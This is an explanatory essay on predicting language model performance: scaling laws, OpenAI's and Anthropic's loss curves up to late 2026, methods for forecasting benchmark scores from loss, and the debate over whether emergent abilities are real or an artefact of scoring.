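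The comparison with physics needs this kind of evidence, since the forecast came before the result and covered a very large gap. But it is only one success, from a company that chose what to publish. Developers have little reason to announce a run that missed its predicted loss, so the public record probably looks better than the companies' internal records.

### What has to stay the same

A scaling law describes one recipe, meaning a particular network design, training procedure and collection of text. If a developer changes any of these, the law's constants may no longer apply.

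Small technical details can change the recommended size of a model by a large factor. Kaplan and Hoffmann had given developers contradictory advice about how large to make a model, and in 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the gap to three such details. Kaplan's group had left out the operations in the network's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and not tuned the settings separately for each model size.

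The formula also assumes a steady supply of new text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, point out that a developer who filters the available text too strictly has to train on the remainder dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. They add that frontier developers now train models on up to 100 times as much text as Hoffmann's rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. Training on that much text is far outside the range in which Hoffmann fitted his constants.

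Losses can be compared only when models are tested on the same text. Even then, the comparison can mislead if the models were trained on different text, because one training set may resemble the test text more than another.

Patel and Han ran into this problem when they tried to measure how much recipes had improved. They combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained small models with these combinations, using up to 10^19 operations. Because the text varied, they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of losses. Better data let a model reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute, and better methods let it do so with a bit more than a quarter. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, nearly doubling efficiency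 every year.

No scaling law fitted in 2019 included that factor of 44. Someone who knew exactly how much compute a developer would use in 2025 would still have predicted too high a loss, because they would have assumed the old training methods. The size of the gain for frontier models is also uncertain. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since large ones have the capacity to absorb a lot of poor text.

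*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little or even do harm in small runs but help more as compute grows. In its invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A method like that makes the curve steeper, whereas the improvements Hestness studied only lowered it. A developer who tested such a method only on small models might discard it.

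### OpenAI's losses from 2022 to 2026

Companies constantly change their recipes, so a chart of loss by date combines the effects of compute and new recipes. Pachocki published such a chart on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It shows the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Two Chinese news reports, 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), list several of the values. The last column converts these to perplexity.

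| Model | Year | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line in February would have given a predicted fall of less than 0.02 over the following nine months, whereas the fall on the later line was nearly 0.12.

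OpenAI's curve became steeper, and more compute under an unchanged recipe can't easily produce that shape. In Hoffmann's formula, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, so compute that grows at a steady rate gives a curve that flattens. Either compute suddenly grew much faster or the recipe improved a great deal, or both.

The figure of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. A straight line fits the early years badly because the loss dropped by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then hardly moved. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. Some of the points may also not be separate results. GPT-4o and o1 have practically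 the same loss, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, which suggests that OpenAI built all three on the same base model or on closely related ones.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

Better algorithms and data must be part of the answer, but they don't explain the timing on their own. If efficiency roughly doubles every year, as in Patel and Han's experiment, the loss should fall fairly steadily, so something must have made the improvements arrive faster or all at once.

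Enormous training runs do not seem to have been the cause, at least at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. OpenAI has not published comparable figures alongside its chart. Raschka wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how far each new model fell below the previous model's curve. Without that plot, outsiders can't separate the effect of compute from that of the training recipe.

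A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. The bend in METR's chart comes at about the same time. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for another, larger run. In gw's view, this is the default explanation unless a more exciting one proves better.

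The data fit it well. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a lower loss than OpenAI's other models of that year, and Mowshowitz observes that the much later GPT-5.5 only reached a similar loss. So part of the steep fall in 2026 returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. Davidson's scale-dependent methods would add to the effect. If researchers spend two years collecting improvements that help mainly in large runs, and no larger run succeeds in that time, the gains will all appear at once in the first larger run that succeeds.

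If this fully explains the fall, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. There is no sign of that yet in the unreleased model of November 2026, whose loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this is only one model.

虎嗅网 reports that one OpenAI researcher traced a key insight in the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra to discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent, and that another had an idea for an algorithm that worked only after Codex suggested a change. These are anecdotes about individual ideas, and nobody knows how long the researchers would have needed without help.

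The timing also limits how much AI help can explain. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 23 percent of the time in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. The curve bent in February, when the agents were no better than in March, and the models released that month had been pretrained even earlier. AI help may well have steepened the last part of the curve, but it is unlikely to have started the fall.

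### Could the chart be misleading?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. One of his concerns is that the company tested its models on code. If newer models train on more code, their loss on code will fall faster than their loss on language in general.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence on this from 19 models whose parameters anyone can download. He measured the loss of their base models on nine collections of web text, code and other material, all newer than the models' training data, and grouped the collections into three mixes. Models that did well on one mix did well on the others, so it hardly mattered whether he included code. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it, because the correlations between single collections were sometimes weaker, and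 OpenAI used only one collection. A pattern across many developers also can't show whether one of them changed its mixture of training text in early 2026.

Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also cause errors. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for it. Suppose a model's negative logarithms for a piece of code add up to 900. If the old tokenizer splits the code into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If the new one splits it into 950 longer tokens, the loss rises to 0.95, although the model is no worse at predicting the code. To avoid this, researchers can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens.

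An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was and METR's ratio too high. But the switch happened in 2024 and can't have caused a fall in 2026. A tokenizer change could have caused that fall only if OpenAI had adopted a tokenizer with shorter tokens around the time of the bend.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its sample of held-out code is small. That makes each value less certain, but chance alone is unlikely to push a whole series of models in the same direction, especially as they were all tested on the same text. Mowshowitz thinks the curve could be an artefact but doubts that it is.

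Techkoll reports that two indexes which combine scores from many benchmarks show no break in early 2026, but these indexes can't settle whether the break in the loss is real. They would count heavily against OpenAI's chart if benchmark scores depended on the loss alone. But the scores also depend on how well a model uses long written reasoning, and three METR researchers suggest that progress in such reasoning may have kept the scores rising while the loss stayed flat.

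### The shape of Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan answered OpenAI's chart with Anthropic's own. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes are comparable.

机器之心 lists the models' losses. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, had a loss of 0.237. Three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

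The curve, which 机器之心 describes as plunging in 2026, bends much less sharply than OpenAI's. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The rate roughly doubled, whereas Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold increase for OpenAI.

Part of even this doubling may come from how the models are dated. The unreleased August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which customers got only later. A line that plots models by release date and then switches to internal dates for unreleased models skips that delay, so it looks steeper at the end than it would if every model were plotted by its internal date. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then.

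The comparison supports the idea of a backlog. If AI help or some widely shared discovery had made pretraining research several times as productive, Anthropic's curve should bend about as sharply, but it bends much less. The sharp bend occurred at the company whose loss had stayed flat for years. Research at both companies may still have sped up moderately in the second half of 2026, when AI agents were more capable, but there are too few models to establish this.

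### A law for one recipe, a trend across many

The curve that relates loss to computing power is like a law of physics in that it keeps its shape when developers change their methods. A power law with a floor has fitted one training recipe after another. Unlike in physics, the constants don't carry over, so developers have to measure them again on small models each time.

Once a company has settled on a recipe for its next model, it can train a series of small versions and forecast the loss of the large one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool, partly because Anthropic can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a company can't use the curve to predict the recipe it will be using two years later, because that depends on ideas its researchers haven't had yet.

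Outsiders see neither the small runs nor the recipe, so they can only extend the trend over time, which combines the effects of spending, inventions, failed runs and release dates. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, and Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear at around 0.70. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at METR's later rate, or about 17 months at the earlier rate.

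## Predicting a test score from the loss

A company that has correctly forecast its next model's loss still doesn't know how many chemistry questions the model will get right. To predict that, it needs a second curve, fitted to existing models, that relates loss to scores on the chemistry test. Researchers call a model's score on anything other than next-token prediction its downstream performance. Some forecasts of downstream performance have been very accurate, but on many tests the scores don't follow a curve that anyone could extend.

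### Two steps

The simplest way to forecast a test score is to plot past scores against compute and extend the line, but this is unreliable because scores have a floor and a ceiling. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on a four-option test, and no model can score more than 100. Between those limits, scores often follow an S-shaped curve. A line fitted only to the flat beginning of the curve will predict no progress, and one fitted only to the steep middle will predict too much.

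Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, split the forecast into two steps. The first predicts the task loss, which is the loss on only the test's correct answers. Task loss can fall steadily while a model still scores no better than chance, so even very small models help predict it. The second converts task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

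In an invented example, three small models have task losses of 1.60, 1.30 and 1.09. The excess over a floor of 0.60 shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with every tenfold increase in compute, so the next two models should reach about 0.94 and 0.84. The three models' scores on a four-option test fit this curve:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10 × (task loss − 1.00)))

The 0.25 is the score from guessing. At a task loss of 1.00, accuracy is halfway between the guessing score and a perfect score, and the 10 sets how steeply accuracy changes around that point.

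| Compute | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.60 | 25% |
| 10^21 | 1.30 | 29% |
| 10^22 | 1.09 | 47% |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 0.94 | 73% |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 0.84 | 87% |

The forecast depends heavily on the third model. Suppose the developer had tested only the first two, and the halfway point was really at 0.95. Those two models would then score 25 and 27 percent. On a 200-question test, those scores are hard to distinguish from 25 and 29 percent. But accuracy at 10^23 operations would be 64 percent instead of 73, even if the task loss was forecast perfectly.

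Bhagia and colleagues fitted their curves to about 1,400 points, many of them from copies of the small models saved partway through training. The points from different models tended to fall on the same curve. Training all the small models took about 1 percent of the compute used to train the two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, whose scores they wanted to predict. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, and the average error on four others was about 7 points.

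The researchers had to fit a separate curve for each test because the halfway point and steepness differ between tests. A developer who knows the curve for chemistry questions can't use it for legal ones.

### The forecast of GPT-4's programming

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers predicted both GPT-4's loss and how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A computer runs each program the model writes and checks the results. The researchers registered their predictions before GPT-4's training ended, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

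They predicted the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, using this formula:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × compute^(−k)

The logarithm gives hard problems a lot of weight. Raising the pass rate on one problem from 2 to 4 percent counts as much as raising it on another from 50 to 100 percent. A model that solves one problem half the time and another 2 percent of the time gets (0.69 + 3.91) / 2 = 2.30, the same as a model that solves both 10 percent of the time.

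But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula doesn't work for a problem that a model never solves. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them.

The chart in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* covers the 23 problems in the third-easiest group, and GPT-4's result is very close to the prediction. OpenAI reported that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

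This was a real forecast of a useful skill, but the choice of problems made it easier. The method excludes problems that the small models never solve, so it leaves out the cases where the large model gains a new ability. OpenAI also found that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

The report includes a test, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a bad score for GPT-4. In this test, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, whatever the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 did very well.

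### Wrong answers count too

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as to the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains how this makes scores hard to predict.

A tester starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The tester then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options to get the correct answer's share. The model gets the question right if that share is the largest. Suppose the correct answer on a four-option question has a share of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong answer, but wrong if all of it is on one wrong answer.

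A larger model can have a lower loss on the right answer than a smaller one and still get the question wrong. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.05, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.20, but the larger model gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

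Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated how strongly the results on each question correlated with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when they used the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. When they divided that probability by the total probability of the listed options, the share fell to about 40 percent, and it was lower still for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

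Partial credit didn't solve the problem. The Brier score rewards a model for putting more probability on the right answer even when it picks a wrong one, but it also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided among the wrong answers. Fluctuations cancel out over many questions in the loss, but they don't necessarily cancel out in test scores. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one.

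Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question. They were somewhat encouraged that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising what an answer should look like. But at any given probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

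Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores more accurately than this analysis might lead one to expect. They used the same training recipe for all their models and forecast the average score on a test, so the competition between right and wrong answers may have changed in a similar way from model to model. A developer would still have to check whether this holds for each test.

### A better loss with worse answers

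Even on a yes-or-no test, a model with a lower loss can be less accurate. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 80 percent of the questions and 0.4 on the others. It is 80 percent accurate, with a loss of 0.59. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 90 percent of the questions but only 0.001 on the rest. It is 90 percent accurate, but its loss is 0.70 because confident mistakes add so much to the loss.

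*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off in general and shows that when a model becomes more confident, perplexity favours it only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. The paper also proves a result about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If a compact transformer predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has a very low perplexity but still makes a mistake.

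A model can have a low average loss on a long text and still make a serious error. If it gives 999 tokens of a calculation a probability of 0.999 each and one crucial digit a probability of 0.01, its average loss is less than 0.006, but its final answer will probably be wrong.

### How often the curves fit

These examples show that a forecast can fail, but not how often. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined how accuracy changed with the loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, accuracy improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 were irregular. On some, larger models did worse, or accuracy rose and then fell. Others had scores too noisy to extrapolate, no trend at all, or a sudden rise after a long flat stretch. Researchers dispute whether such sudden rises are real, but either way, a forecaster who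 has only the flat stretch would struggle to predict the later scores.

The 39 percent figure comes from one collection of tasks and fairly small models. The tasks were well known, so Lourie and colleagues hadn't picked them for odd behavior. But a task with no trend among small models may show one among larger ones. They saw something like this with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, and a clearer one in a study that covered a wider range of losses.

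Details of the test also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose smoothly as loss fell in one study but went up and down in another, even though both trained models on the same collection of web text. The studies differed in network design, task wording and the number of answer choices.

The forecaster also has to decide which text to measure the loss on. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the C4 and RedPajama models had the same accuracy at the same loss when the loss was measured on web text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much more accurate than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering conversational questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which collection looked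 better.

This is a reason for caution with OpenAI's chart, which measures loss only on code. A drop in that loss may come with a large gain on programming tests and a smaller gain on others, and the relative sizes of these gains may change with the training text.

Averages over many tasks tend to be easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Samir Gadre and colleagues, who originally tested models on these 46 tasks, found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks than on individual ones. Predicting an average helps an investor who wants to know whether the next model will be better overall, but it doesn't help a government worried about one particular skill.

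### What has to stay the same this time

Two models with the same loss usually get similar scores, even if one reached that loss by being larger and the other by training on more text. The main condition seems to be that they trained on the same kind of text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on predicting large models from small ones, cites a 2025 study by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The researchers changed the model's size, settings, network design and even its tokenizer, and models with the same loss still had similar abilities as long as the training data stayed the same.

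This finding helps explain the irregular results. A loss is an average over many kinds of text, so two models can have the same loss but different strengths. One may predict recipes unusually well and the other legal contracts. Changing the training data is the surest way to produce such differences.

Developers change the data all the time. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data had done more than better training methods to reduce the compute a model needs. So the changes that have improved models most are also the most likely to make an old curve inaccurate.

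Post-training also makes test scores harder to predict, because the curve for a base model is of little use in predicting what happens when reinforcement learning begins. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes the results of downstream forecasting as mixed, partly because each stage of training has its own settings to tune and the errors accumulate.

### Using everyone's models

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models for every question. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the scores of 77 public base models, from 21 families, on eight common benchmarks.

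The eight scores were closely related. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method for finding the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought this to about 97 percent. A forecaster can therefore replace the eight scores with a model's position on these three dimensions and lose little information.

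Within each family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families used compute much more efficiently than others. A tenfold increase in compute raised the general ability measure by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 models and by only 0.13 in its older OPT models. Ruan and colleagues assumed that families differ only in this efficiency, and that models with the same abilities get the same score on a new task, whatever their family. They could then fit one S-shaped curve per task to all the models.

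To test the method, they fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. They chose four tasks that other researchers had described as emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks they allowed only especially small models, since otherwise many of the models used for fitting would already have had nearly perfect scores. Taking the square root of their average squared errors gives a typical error in percentage points:

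| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from the three abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The abilities predicted scores better than compute did on every task, and by a wide margin in arithmetic. An error of 10 points is still large for deciding whether a model can be trusted with a calculation, but it is small enough to forecast roughly when scores will rise steeply.

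The method also worked on tests of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps. Using only results from weaker models, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two such tests quite closely. Programming ability was the most informative predictor. But they predicted scores for only one or two top models, which already existed, so luck could have played a part.

The later predictions in "Observational Scaling Laws" are better evidence. In May 2024 the paper published its formulas, with a promise to check them on models that hadn't come out yet. By September, 20 new models were available for the test, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, far larger than any model used to fit the original curves. The paper reported that the predictions were accurate for the new models.

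That success was limited to a four-month period and to base models with simple prompts. Ruan and colleagues note that they didn't study further training or letting models use a lot of computation while answering, both of which have since become central to how developers improve models. They also didn't account for test questions that had leaked into the training text.

A more basic limit is that someone normally has to test a new model on the standard benchmarks before placing it on the three dimensions. The method then predicts the model's score on another test, which saves money if that test is expensive. To forecast the score before training, a developer would have to extrapolate the relationship between compute and abilities in its own model family, and assume that the next model will follow it.

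More recently, Ivanov used the loss and release date of 19 open models to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Loss and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. But he fitted the formula to the same 19 models, so it has yet to predict the score of a new model. He needed the release date because models with the same loss have become more capable over time, largely through better post-training.

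### Predicting one question at a time

A single score doesn't show which questions a model gets right. Two models may both score 60 percent, one because it lacks knowledge and the other because it reasons badly. The first will do much better than the second on a new test that requires mostly reasoning.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues used this idea in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, specialised knowledge or sustained attention, and had a language model rate more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. They then compared the ratings with the answers of 15 models to measure each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. They also trained a separate program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given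 model would answer it correctly.

Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the work, reported that the predictions were right about 88 percent of the time for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model. How impressive that is depends on how hard the questions were for the models, because if a model gets 80 percent of them right, someone who always predicts success will also be right 80 percent of the time. The more useful result is that the ratings also helped with kinds of task the program hadn't seen, where an overall score is of little use to a forecaster.

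Unlike the S-shaped curves, this method does not require past scores on a test, so it can be used on a new test as soon as people have written and rated the questions. But it starts from the measured abilities of an existing model. To forecast the next model's score, someone would also have to predict how much that model will improve on each of the 18 scales, and better training data or reinforcement learning may help with some scales much more than others.

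### A loss with no test attached

In November 2026, Pachocki made a forecast that is not tied to any test. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects more transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he wrote, adding that developers may not be testing for them yet. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage.

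OpenAI's best unreleased model is close to this range. Its loss was 0.732, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 48 percent. That probability would be just under 50 percent at a loss of 0.70 and just over 50 percent at 0.68. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI will pass through the whole range within about four months.

A loss of 0.70 has no special significance outside OpenAI. Anthropic's tokenizer uses more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out, which lowers the loss per token. All of Anthropic's published losses are below 0.32, but that does not mean Claude 1 had passed Pachocki's threshold in 2023.

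His forecast is also hard to check. Almost any striking new skill in a model with a loss of 0.69 could count as a success, and if none appeared, people might not have found it yet. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, by contrast, named the problems and the pass rates, so the results could have shown it to be wrong. His forecast is reasonable as a warning to prepare for surprises, since earlier falls in loss did come with new abilities, but it does not help a developer decide which surprises to prepare for.

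An older online comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, contains an imagined conversation with a forecaster in the same position. The forecaster has no idea when learning from the prompt will appear or what a model with a trillion parameters will be like, but can "draw the line in perplexity".

OpenAI predicted both GPT-4's loss and its pass rates on a set of programming problems, and was nearly right about both. So Yudkowsky's remark, quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss is a little too strong if it covers every kind of ability. But smaller models could already solve some of the programming problems some of the time. To make the same kind of forecast for an entirely new ability, someone would first have to think of a test for it and then find a small model that occasionally passes.

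## Abilities that appear suddenly

On some tasks, successively larger language models score no better than chance until one does well. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested, because it may come from how the tasks are scored rather than from the models. Some researchers have looked for ways to predict the jumps.

### The list that started the argument

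Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples from earlier experiments and popularised the narrow sense of "emergent". On a chart of score against compute, each ability stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it. They compared this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Some of their examples come from GPT-3, others from Google's LaMDA and PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher:

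| Ability | Model | Parameters at which it appeared | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Avoiding popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
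| Solving maths problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark when given one example in the prompt. Its developers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, later beat chance once it was large enough, showing that a model didn't need to read in both directions to do so.

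The list includes techniques as well as tasks. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but it helped at 68 billion. A researcher who tried the technique only on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

Wei and colleagues thought the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can bring it out in a smaller model. They also recognized that the way tasks are scored might partly explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the scores were still near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would start to rise.

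### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule could explain most of the sudden jumps on the list. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

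| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Per-token accuracy rises by less with each row of the table, while the chance of a perfect answer rises from one in 165 to three in five. A tester who counted wrong tokens would have seen steady progress from the start.

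Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model in the table has a 55 percent chance of getting none right, so it may look unable to do the task at all. Large gaps between model sizes also exaggerate it. The GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and his co-authors for their experiments had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, so even gradual improvement between those two sizes would look sudden.

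Schaeffer and colleagues had these models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of fully correct answers showed the familiar jump, but the number of tokens that would have to be changed to correct the answers fell smoothly as model size increased. Tests with many more questions showed that even the smallest model was above chance, and that accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as predicted by the formula, which assumes independent errors. That assumption is false, as they acknowledged, but it was close enough for arithmetic.

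They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the right option is the model's first choice. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show how many tasks used those two rules. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks using the Brier score, which gives partial credit, and its jumps disappeared.

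The researchers also created jumps deliberately. Image classifiers normally improve smoothly with size, but when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, an "ability" suddenly appeared.

Real jumps may still happen, as the paper explicitly acknowledges, but there is reason to distrust a single striking chart. About 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make 88,000 combinations, and a few of those will show a jump by chance.

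### What the scoring argument leaves open

A scoring rule that gives no partial credit is often the right one. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that crashes on its last line. Several researchers have made this argument in reply, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, which no formula can settle.

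A forecaster cares more about whether something measurable rises before the score does. In the ten-token example, per-token accuracy does, so someone who had measured it at 0.6 and 0.8 could have anticipated the later scores. But most useful tasks have many correct answers. A programming problem can have thousands of working solutions, so a tester can't just look up the probability of a single correct answer.

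In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by letting a model try each question until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times. With this method, called PassUntil, a first success on attempt 50,000 gives an estimated pass rate of 0.002 percent, where an ordinary test would have recorded zero. They then fitted these rates with nearly the same formula that OpenAI had used for GPT-4's programming ability, with model size in place of compute.

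Researchers used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. Their best forecast, made by fitting a separate curve to each problem, was 5.987 percent on HumanEval, and the actual score was 5.990 percent. For a second series of models, trained on different data, the errors were about 3 percent of the score on HumanEval and 19 percent on a task of guessing films from emoji. These are good results for such low scores, but the forecasts didn't extend far, because the model being predicted used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model used to fit the curves.

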